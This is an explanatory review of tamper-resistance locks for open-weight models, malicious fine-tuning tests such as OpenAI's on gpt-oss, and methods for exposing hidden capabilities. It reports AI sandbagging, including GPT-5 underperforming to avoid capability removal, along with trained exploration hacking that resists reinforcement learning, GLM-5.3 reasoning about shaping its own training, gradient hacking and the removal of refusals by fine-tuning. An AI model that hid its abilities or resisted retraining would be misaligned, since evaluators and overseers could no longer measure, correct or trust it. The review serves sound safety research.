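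Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After some tuning, one cut a Qwen3 model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company whose customers might weaken a model by accident, but it would not stop a determined attacker. *TamperTest*, a framework that tracks models throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, also revealed failures in existing defences.

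All of these scores concern refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that never learned the hazardous knowledge, so their results are not evidence against filtering. They also chose models whose weights anyone can modify with the usual computing resources, so the results do not apply to DLR-LOCK.

### What a lock costs attackers and researchers

The obstruction view holds that locks burden testers more than attackers. In an invented example, a fine-tuning run normally costs $5 and a lock raises that to $50. An attacker who succeeds on the tenth attempt then pays $500 instead of $50, which is hardly a deterrent. A study as large as that of Hossain and colleagues needs up to 40 × 9 × 21 = 7,560 runs. One of their nine attacks involves no training, so at most 6,720 of these runs would become more expensive. If all 21 models had the lock, the cost of those runs would rise from $33,600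 to $336,000.

Tamper resistance multiplies the work of fine-tuning by the same factor for everyone, but researchers have to keep testing after the first attack that succeeds, whereas an attacker can stop there. An attacker can also read published studies to learn which methods work. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which attack settings a thorough test can safely leave out.

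The example exaggerates the problem in that most studies do not cover 21 locked models. A developer checking one model in the same way would need at most 320 training runs, and its bill would rise from $1,600 to $16,000. Good settings found on an unlocked model may not carry over to a locked one, so searching there first may not save money. In one experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues, the locked model did best at a learning rate three times the one that was cheapest for the original.

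Researchers might need to remove the lock only once, since they could then share the unlocked copy and run all their experiments on it with the usual amount of computation. For DLR-LOCK, removing the lock means training ordinary MLPs to imitate the thin chains. On the smallest model, Sakamoto and colleagues found that this took at least 50 times as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps.

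Whether removing the lock is worthwhile depends on how many experiments researchers plan to run. A 5,000-step run on the locked model takes about 1.3 times as much computation as an ordinary run, while the original model can reach the same result with about 0.2 times as much. Each experiment on an unlocked copy therefore saves about 1.1 ordinary runs' worth of computation, and removing the lock saves computation overall after roughly 45 experiments. This is a rough estimate from one small model. The number would be higher for shorter experiments and lower when measuring time instead of computation. Still, the estimate suggests that a large research programme would do better to remove the lock than to work around it.

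If researchers post an unlocked model publicly, attackers can download it too, and the lock no longer protects anything. If they share it only within a trusted group, they have to decide who can join and prevent leaks, just as a developer that grants exemptions does. Criminals who remove a lock don't have this problem, since they lose nothing if their copy spreads. Responsible researchers may therefore end up paying to remove the same lock several times, unless the developer gives them an unlocked version.

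### What today's locks would and would not prevent

Researchers can currently remove refusals from open-weight models. The defences that Hossain and colleagues tested would add some trial and error but would rarely stop the work. A bigger problem is that some defences damage a model's general abilities. Someone testing a damaged model might conclude that it is not dangerous, when the original or a copy that kept more of its abilities would be.

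Filtering would interfere with a narrower range of work. A researcher could still train a filtered model to deceive or flatter, because neither requires knowledge of pathogens. But to measure how much the model would help a bioterrorist who had collected the missing data, the researcher would have to assemble similar data, which could cost far more than the computing.

DLR-LOCK would affect every kind of fine-tuning. Researchers could still run single experiments on small models, but large searches would become slow. The extra memory use would most affect people with one processor. DLR-LOCK could also slow interpretability methods that depend on gradients.

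None of these experiments tried to protect a model's character, so what follows is inference. A version of TAR for character would have to simulate attempts to make the model dishonest or cruel, and then resist them. Filtering looks less promising because *Deep Ignorance* suggests that propensities do not depend on precise knowledge. DLR-LOCK would slow changes to character, as it slows all fine-tuning. But if a model can already simulate many personas, switching between them might resemble the sentiment task, which needed no extra data. In that case the lock would slow fine-tuning but do little to protect the model's character.

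If a much stronger lock raised the cost of a run from $5 to $5,000, most university groups could not afford even a modest search. They would have to get an unlocked copy from the developer or use older models without the lock. A lock's strength is limited because anyone who can run a model can also train a new one to imitate its answers. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can withstand an attacker who can afford this, and they estimate the cost to be of about the same order as pretraining. Governments and large companies could pay that once and then experiment freely. The strongest possible lock would therefore stop small-time criminals and independent researchers, but not the best-funded attackers.

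## Estimating the worst a model could do

Before a developer releases a model's weights, it needs to know how much harm people could do with the model after modifying it. Tests of the unmodified model can't measure this, because refusals can hide its capabilities. When OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, the model refused long-form questions about creating biological threats and scored zero (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

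### Why testers modify a model first

People who misuse an open-weight model can modify it themselves or use a version that someone else has modified. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential misusers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have roughly the means of an AI developer. A team in the top two tiers can remove the safeguards and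 post the modified model for others to use. The framework therefore assesses a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and calls for tests under adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release.

Testing a model only with prompts can badly underestimate the capabilities that fine-tuning would bring out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attacked the 65 resulting models in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back, and six changed the model's weights or activations.

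One of the most successful suppression methods cut accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack. On 60 of them, it also matched or beat a separate prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute.

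Tampering tests can also help developers of closed models, because nobody can try every possible prompt. When Che and colleagues predicted how well the worst prompt attack would do, adding tampering results to their data raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. A fine-tuning result can serve as a conservative estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve. All the models tested were derived from one 8-billion-parameter model, so others may behave differently. The estimate would no longer be conservative if a safeguard made a model harder to fine-tune but no harder to jailbreak.

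### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally capable model from scratch.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. After they mildly adjusted the training settings, the model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

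The researchers also trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version with a web browser on a mixture of public, internal and expert-written data. Early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they added data for that task. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. This version had a terminal and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

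The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers also tested three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss improved substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and used the browser. It still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3 on every internal test except one, which covers practical know-how that rarely appears in print. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead on that test, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release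 Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points. The model card covers the release version and Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier one, so the figures are not exactly comparable. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

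OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models depended partly on timing, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study and raised the baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one looked like a small step.

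The researchers did not fine-tune the open-weight rivals, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. But the absolute scores may be too low, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the pretraining data. Apart from that filtering, OpenAI reported no training for tamper resistance, so its testers had little resistance to overcome. A similar study of a model trained to resist tampering could be much harder.

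### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, another closed OpenAI model. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

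METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. For example, OpenAI corrected a test of laboratory procedures that had overestimated performance, and added training data that resembled the test more closely. It also reported more clearly which failures came from refusals.

METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was that OpenAI provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

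The missing thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the laboratory-procedure test. The classification of a fine-tuned model could therefore have depended on that one test, and outsiders had no way to know what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. The review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights, which others could misuse.

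### Tests published since gpt-oss

When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. At least one developer has done so since. The AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cybersecurity tasks. It found no new uplift compared with existing open-weight models, but it published no scores for these versions. It also described only training that removed refusals, whereas OpenAI had run a more demanding test by also training its model to become better at dangerous tasks.

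OpenAI did not repeat the exercise for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* argues that the earlier results still apply because the company added no biological or cybersecurity data.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a weak reason to skip the test, because a non-expert can download a copy that an expert has modified. Meta says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

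### When attackers can spend more than testers

Let C(b) be the highest capability that anyone with a budget b for computing, data and staff time can elicit from a model. C(b) never falls as b rises, because a team with a larger budget can always do whatever a team with a smaller one does. A tester with budget t finds at most C(t). If an attacker has a larger budget a, the test can underestimate the risk by C(a) − C(t) or more.

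This can happen without any lock, but a lock can make it worse. In the simplest case, the lock multiplies the budget needed for every result by κ, the factor in Sakamoto and colleagues' definition. The locked model's capability at budget b is then C(b/κ), so the capability gap between attacker and tester becomes C(a/κ) − C(t/κ).

The following numbers are invented. An unlocked model scores 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge after someone spends $10 on elicitation, 22% after $100, 40% after $1,000, 70% after $10,000 and 78% after $100,000. The developer will not release a model that can score above 60%. The tester has $10,000 and the attacker has $100,000.

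| Lock factor κ | Tester finds | Attacker reaches | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lock) | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 100 | 22% | 40% | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

A lock is most misleading when it stops the tester but not the attacker. Without a lock, the tester's result is slightly too low but still leads to the right decision. With the tenfold lock, the tester measures 40% and approves a model from which the attacker can get 70%. The thousandfold lock stops both of them, so the test is almost accurate again.

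The size of the underestimate depends on how the score rises with spending. If every tenfold increase in spending raised the score by the same amount, fine-tuning resistance would leave the underestimate unchanged, but it could still push the tester's result below the developer's limit.

Che and colleagues used a small testing budget of at most 16 steps per fine-tuning attack. This was enough to undo seven of the eight suppression methods. Against the eighth, TAR, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the score by more than 10 points. Since TAR trains against 64-step attacks, a 16-step test could not show what a longer attack would recover.

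OpenAI's testers probably had more resources than almost any criminal, so outside evaluators are more likely to face this problem. Even so, released weights remain available for years, while computing gets cheaper and attackers find better methods. Strong resistance to fine-tuning could also make testing expensive for a developer. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $6.3 million at an illustrative $3 per hour. If resistance raised the cost of a fine-tuning study from $1 million to $10 million, the study would cost more than the computing for the original training run.

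### Reporting resistance as a cost curve

A defender of locks could reply that the attacker in the invented example also did worse. With the tenfold lock, $100,000 buys a score of 70% instead of 78%, and $10,000 buys 40% instead of 70%. If most would-be attackers have $10,000 or less, the lock has reduced the risk and the tester has measured the reduction correctly. The tester's only mistake is presenting 40% as the worst case for every attacker, rather than for those with $10,000 to spend.

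Developers could avoid this mistake by publishing a cost curve showing the capability reached at several budgets. The most useful number might be the smallest budget at which the model crosses the developer's limit. In the example, that budget is between $1,000 and $10,000 for the unlocked model, and between $10,000 and $100,000 with the tenfold lock. A tester who stopped at $10,000 on the locked model would know only that it had not yet crossed the limit.

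Wallace and colleagues published parts of such a curve. They plotted biology scores over the course of training and found that taking a majority vote among many answers did not improve the results. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level cybersecurity challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk detection on a live system. Most of these measurements vary the effort put into using the model, whereas a lock's cost curve would have to vary the effort put into fine-tuning it.

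How strong a safeguard looks also depends on the unit used to measure tampering. Casper and colleagues note that researchers use tokens, steps, computation or effort. Removing a safeguard may take thousands of steps but cost very little. A dollar figure is easier to interpret, but it goes out of date as computing gets cheaper.

A cost curve covers only the attacks and budgets that someone has tried. A flat stretch does not guarantee that the model will resist a larger budget. For example, the version of TAR that Tamirisa and colleagues rejected lost its resistance after a few steps. Developers should focus mainly on the budget of the best-resourced actor who might share an unlocked copy, even if typical criminals have far less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved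 problem.

### Testing the unlocked version instead

Testers could avoid a lock by fine-tuning a version of the model without it. If the lock only makes capabilities harder to reach, the unlocked model will do at least as well as the locked one at any budget. In the simple model above, a tester who spends t on the unlocked version gets the same result as an attacker who spends κt on the locked one. The tester with $10,000 would measure a score of 70%, the same score the attacker gets by spending $100,000 on the model with the tenfold lock.

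This bound does not cover attackers whose budgets exceed κt, and it depends on an accurate estimate of κ. Developers' claims about resistance have often failed in outside tests. If an attacker finds an easy way to remove the lock, the tester once again needs a budget as large as the attacker's.

Testing only the unlocked version could also make a developer too cautious. The results would not reflect the protection the lock provides, so the developer might withhold a model that it could have released safely. Testing both versions would avoid this by also measuring how much harder the lock makes an attack.

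An unlocked version does not always exist. A developer may have kept no copy from before character training, for example, or may have trained only on filtered data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology-related pretraining datasets. To test whether this had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and was trained without the reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way and found similar biology scores, which suggests that the reduction had little effect. The two models may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss.

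If a developer released a model that resists fine-tuning but tested a version without that resistance, outsiders would find it harder to check the results. OpenAI did not publish its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss models, but anyone with enough money and expertise can attempt a similar experiment on the public weights. If those weights resisted fine-tuning and OpenAI had privately tested a version that didn't, outsiders would have to overcome the resistance, obtain the other version or trust OpenAI's account.

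## Finding capabilities that a model hides

Refusals are easy to see, so an evaluator knows when they have distorted a result. A model can also score below its real ability by deliberately giving wrong but plausible answers, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who trusts the low score may approve a dangerous model.

Sandbagging can come from the developer or from the model itself. A company could train a model to do badly on safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for instance through unlearning that suppresses knowledge without removing it. Some models sandbag without anyone intending them to. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 would underperform on tests to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

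Fine-tuning is the usual way to find abilities that a model hides. If the model has already learned a subject, training it on a few correct answers may be enough to make it answer the rest correctly, but a few answers can hardly teach it a new subject. A large, quick improvement therefore suggests that the model already had the ability. Fine-tuning resistance could block that improvement and leave the tester with the original low score.

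### Password-locked models

To test whether the remedy works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The trained models performed well only with the password. The researchers then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password, and compared the results with the password score to see how much they had missed.

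Password-locking trains a model to hide an ability, but it isn't designed to make the model harder to fine-tune.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking for a translation in the manner of a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know which prompt reveals it. These definitions exclude capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Those capabilities also matter for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them.

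In one experiment, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless it was given a password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, repeated training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on demonstrations from one group of problems also restored performance on others, including some hidden behind a different password.

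The results depended heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Training on a weaker model's answers raised performance above the weaker model's level, but didn't recover the full hidden ability. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, unless the demonstrations were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may become unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations.

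### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding capabilities, but an evaluator usually doesn't. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published an experiment on whether evaluators could identify such models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams of three or four people against each other. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. The blue team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tests. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign, but could not compare the five models with one another.

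To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every benign model one of at most 50%, with clear evidence for each accusation. These are its overall estimates:

| Model | What the red team had made | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger that underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
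| Baobab | A benign model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A benign model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A copy of the small benign model, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified only Oak correctly and wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

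Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next word, not just its chosen answers. Its mistakes therefore looked like those of a weaker model. The blue team also hoped that sandbaggers would improve more than benign models when it varied the prompt, but Cedar improved less than Yew.

Benign models aroused suspicion for reasons that seem weak in hindsight. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% on a science test as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Yew behaved like the model the blue team used as its benign standard, but the padding made it look larger, so the team expected more of it and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign models, so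 the red team's efforts probably explain much of the failure.

The blue team's best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes detected signs of deception in Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations. It used only one per test, a correct answer from a stronger model to a question the model had struggled with. It trained the model on this answer many times, then measured its score on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back most. The team's estimate for Cedar went from 25% to 96%. The team also withdrew its accusation against Maple, so it now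 had two correct classifications out of five.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking challenges, and wrongly cleared it. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, a single demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore both sandbaggers' performance. The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much a model was hiding.

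Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept accusing it. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They advise developers to train models on the kind of task they are testing, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

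Training on other tasks was less dependable. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Oak's score on them barely rose after training on any other task. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but the hidden abilities did not return, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had more success with this method, often using examples closer to the test. Still, the result suggests that a helpful-only model could be sandbagging even if it refuses almost nothing.

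The first phase gives some idea of what testers would face if they could not fine-tune a model at all. The blue team also had more time and experience in the second phase, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference between the two. Not every lock would necessarily put testers back in the position of the first phase. Training on one demonstration is a small job, so it might remain practical under DLR-LOCK, which multiplies the time that fine-tuning takes. A lock like TAR would be a bigger obstacle because it is designed to stop hazardous knowledge from coming back under fine-tuning, and testers look for that return as the sign of a hidden capability.

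Taylor and colleagues tested only one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They also caution that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for their own reasons.

### Alternatives to fine-tuning

Testers usually fine-tune a model to reveal abilities it hides. If fine-tuning resistance prevents this, they could try methods that don't involve training the model. Researchers have proposed at least three.

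Noise injection adds small random numbers to a model's weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that these changes should almost never make an honest model much better, but in a sandbagging model they may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before they damage the ability. They calculated an improvement ratio by dividing a model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. Across their main tests, average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for models that had a password lock or instructions to underperform.

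Later results were less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues found average ratios of 1.09 on tasks where their models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. This difference is too small to be much use in a real audit. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that noise injection failed on all 11 of its password-locked models.

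Le and colleagues propose a more precise edit. They record a model's activations while it answers honestly and while it sandbags, and take the difference between the two averages. This difference gives a direction v in the space of activations. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the edit replaces it with

h − (h · v)v + t*v

The first subtraction removes the activations' component along v. The last term adds back t*, the average value when the model is honest. A search procedure chooses the few layers at which to make the edit.

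Earlier attempts to steer sandbagging models this way had mostly failed, which Le and colleagues attribute to a threshold. In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the model was hiding its ability and +68 when it wasn't. As they raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way to +68, then jumped. Setting the value to zero fell short of that threshold and recovered only 26% of the lost performance, while setting it to +68 recovered nearly all of it.

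Across the 11 password-locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, matching fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were enough to find the direction. The method also worked on models without a password, which researchers had trained through reinforcement learning to underperform whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation. Recovery was less consistent on code, where it was good for three models built for programming but fragile for a general-purpose one.

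In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) look for sandbagging in a model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Using a technique from brain research, they measure how closely each pair of heads varies together across 400 questions, keep the strongest 25% of these links, and sort the heads into communities that tend to vary together. They do this while the model answers honestly and compare the result with the model's behaviour when it is told to underperform.

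Niyigaba and colleagues studied four models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters. In all four, the links within communities of attention heads became sparser when the model sandbagged. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads, although the size of the gain varied from model to model. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. They also report further gains from combining the technique with existing elicitation methods.

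| Method | What the tester needs | Main result | Evidence beyond deliberate sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Permission to change weights, and about 500 runs of the test | Clear separation in the original study, weak or none in two later ones | One model |
| Reference-grafting | Activations from honest and sandbagging answers, and permission to edit them | 94–101% recovery on 11 password-locked models | None |
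| Switching off attention heads | Activations from honest and sandbagging answers, and permission to switch off heads | Beat random choices of heads on four models | None |

Only one case, with Mistral Large, involved a model that underperformed without being told to. Tice and colleagues asked it to do its best on a mathematics test, but let it come across a developer's note that the company would not deploy a model that scored too well. Adding noise gave an improvement ratio of 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note had the opposite message. This is encouraging, but it is a single measurement.

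Reference-grafting and the attention-head method both need examples of the model behaving honestly. These are easy to get if the tester knows the password, but in a real audit the tester may not know how to make the model answer honestly, or whether it is sandbagging at all. Le and colleagues used school science questions to find a direction that also brought out hidden hazardous knowledge, so a tester might be able to collect the honest examples on a harmless subject. But this worked only between models that had acquired the sandbagging in the same way, and it probably wouldn't help with a model like Oak, which behaved normally on everything except hacking.

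The most relevant evidence on whether these methods work on hardened models concerns circuit breaking, the defence that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. When Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to a password-locked model, reference-grafting no longer restored coherent answers, because the defence redirected the activations again in later layers and undid the edit. Niyigaba and colleagues included a circuit-broken model in their tests of combined methods, but none of the three studies tried a model with TAR or DLR-LOCK. The compute these methods need would probably stay manageable under DLR-LOCK, since none of them needs gradients.

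### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Wallace and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning to look for the worst that gpt-oss could do. Reinforcement learning has a weakness that supervised fine-tuning lacks. The model learns from its own answers, so if it never produces a good one, the grader has nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as a model deliberately limiting what it tries in order to influence the outcome of training.

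This could work because of how a common training method uses scores. The method collects several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which depends on its score minus the group's average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model.

Jang and colleagues trained models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to restore their performance with reinforcement learning. Several resisted, and one stayed well below its real ability for more than 500 training steps. Others maintained or improved their performance on tasks they had not learned to fail. Only instructing a model to underperform had much less effect, and one such model recovered within 100 steps. Resistance was also harder on tasks that gave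 partial credit, because different answers earned different scores and training could reinforce the better ones.

The countermeasures worked well. A separate AI model that read only the final answers could reliably tell the resisting models from weaker but honest ones. Adding noise temporarily raised the resisting models' scores, though the researchers added it only to the LoRA adapter, where the underperformance was presumably stored. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored performance within about 100 steps in every case they tried.

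These models were easier to catch than some others might be, because they used their private reasoning to write out their plans to underperform, whereas Cedar left no such trace. The good examples may also be hard to get. Jang and colleagues used 2,560 of them for the biosecurity tests, and they acknowledge that a tester facing a dangerous new capability may not have any. The study covered one family of models and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so a different training set-up might have overcome the resistance.

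When a model resists reinforcement learning, testers can fall back on supervised fine-tuning. If the model were also hardened against supervised fine-tuning on hazardous subjects, they would lose that fallback for the capabilities they most want to measure.

Researchers trained all of these models to resist. Jang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary frontier models would resist without being trained to. They placed 12 models in a simulated biosecurity test and left files for them to find, some of which described the training process. An AI judge classified 23% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information, and 18% when they contained the least. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it. Exploration hacking was rare when the models were given only a system prompt stating that they were in training.

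While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research found related reasoning, which they reported in October 2026 in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The test materials did not mention training or future models, but GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do.

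Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers shared. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals afterwards. Their best guess is that the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, as the model got better at working out what would earn a reward. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, not just in the finished model, and urge developers who find it to report it publicly.

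This is the best evidence so far that a model might come to resist retraining without anyone designing it to, but it is evidence only of reasoning. Højmark and Newman did not show that GLM-5.3 changed the outcome of its training or hid an ability from a tester.

### Could a model defeat supervised fine-tuning?

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester chooses the answers, so a model can't protect itself by avoiding good ones. It would have to use gradient hacking. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers this hard for current models, not just unlikely to arise by chance, because fine-tuning easily undoes TAR, a method designed to resist it. A model can influence training only through its outputs and internal activations, and developers can shape those too.

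If the argument is right, a tester with good examples can treat the score after supervised fine-tuning as an upper limit on what the model was hiding. This limit would also be useful outside tests for dangerous knowledge. A reader replying to the post cited a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, that uses supervised fine-tuning to establish an upper limit on how well a model might recognise its own writing. The safety case does not rule out gradient hacking, which it needs to do.

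The post lists several caveats. TAR starts with a finished model, whereas a tendency to resist training might develop much earlier, when it could become more deeply embedded. TAR and similar methods may be poor, and better ones could succeed. The comparison assumes a model with roughly human abilities, and a far more intelligent one might find a method its developers had missed. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning on questions with known answers, which is a small part of how developers train models today.

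Readers raised the further problem that a model could use reinforcement learning, where it has more influence, to reach a state that later supervised fine-tuning doesn't change. For example, it might acquire a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. Removing that behaviour could require knowing the trigger, which might be buried in an enormous training log.

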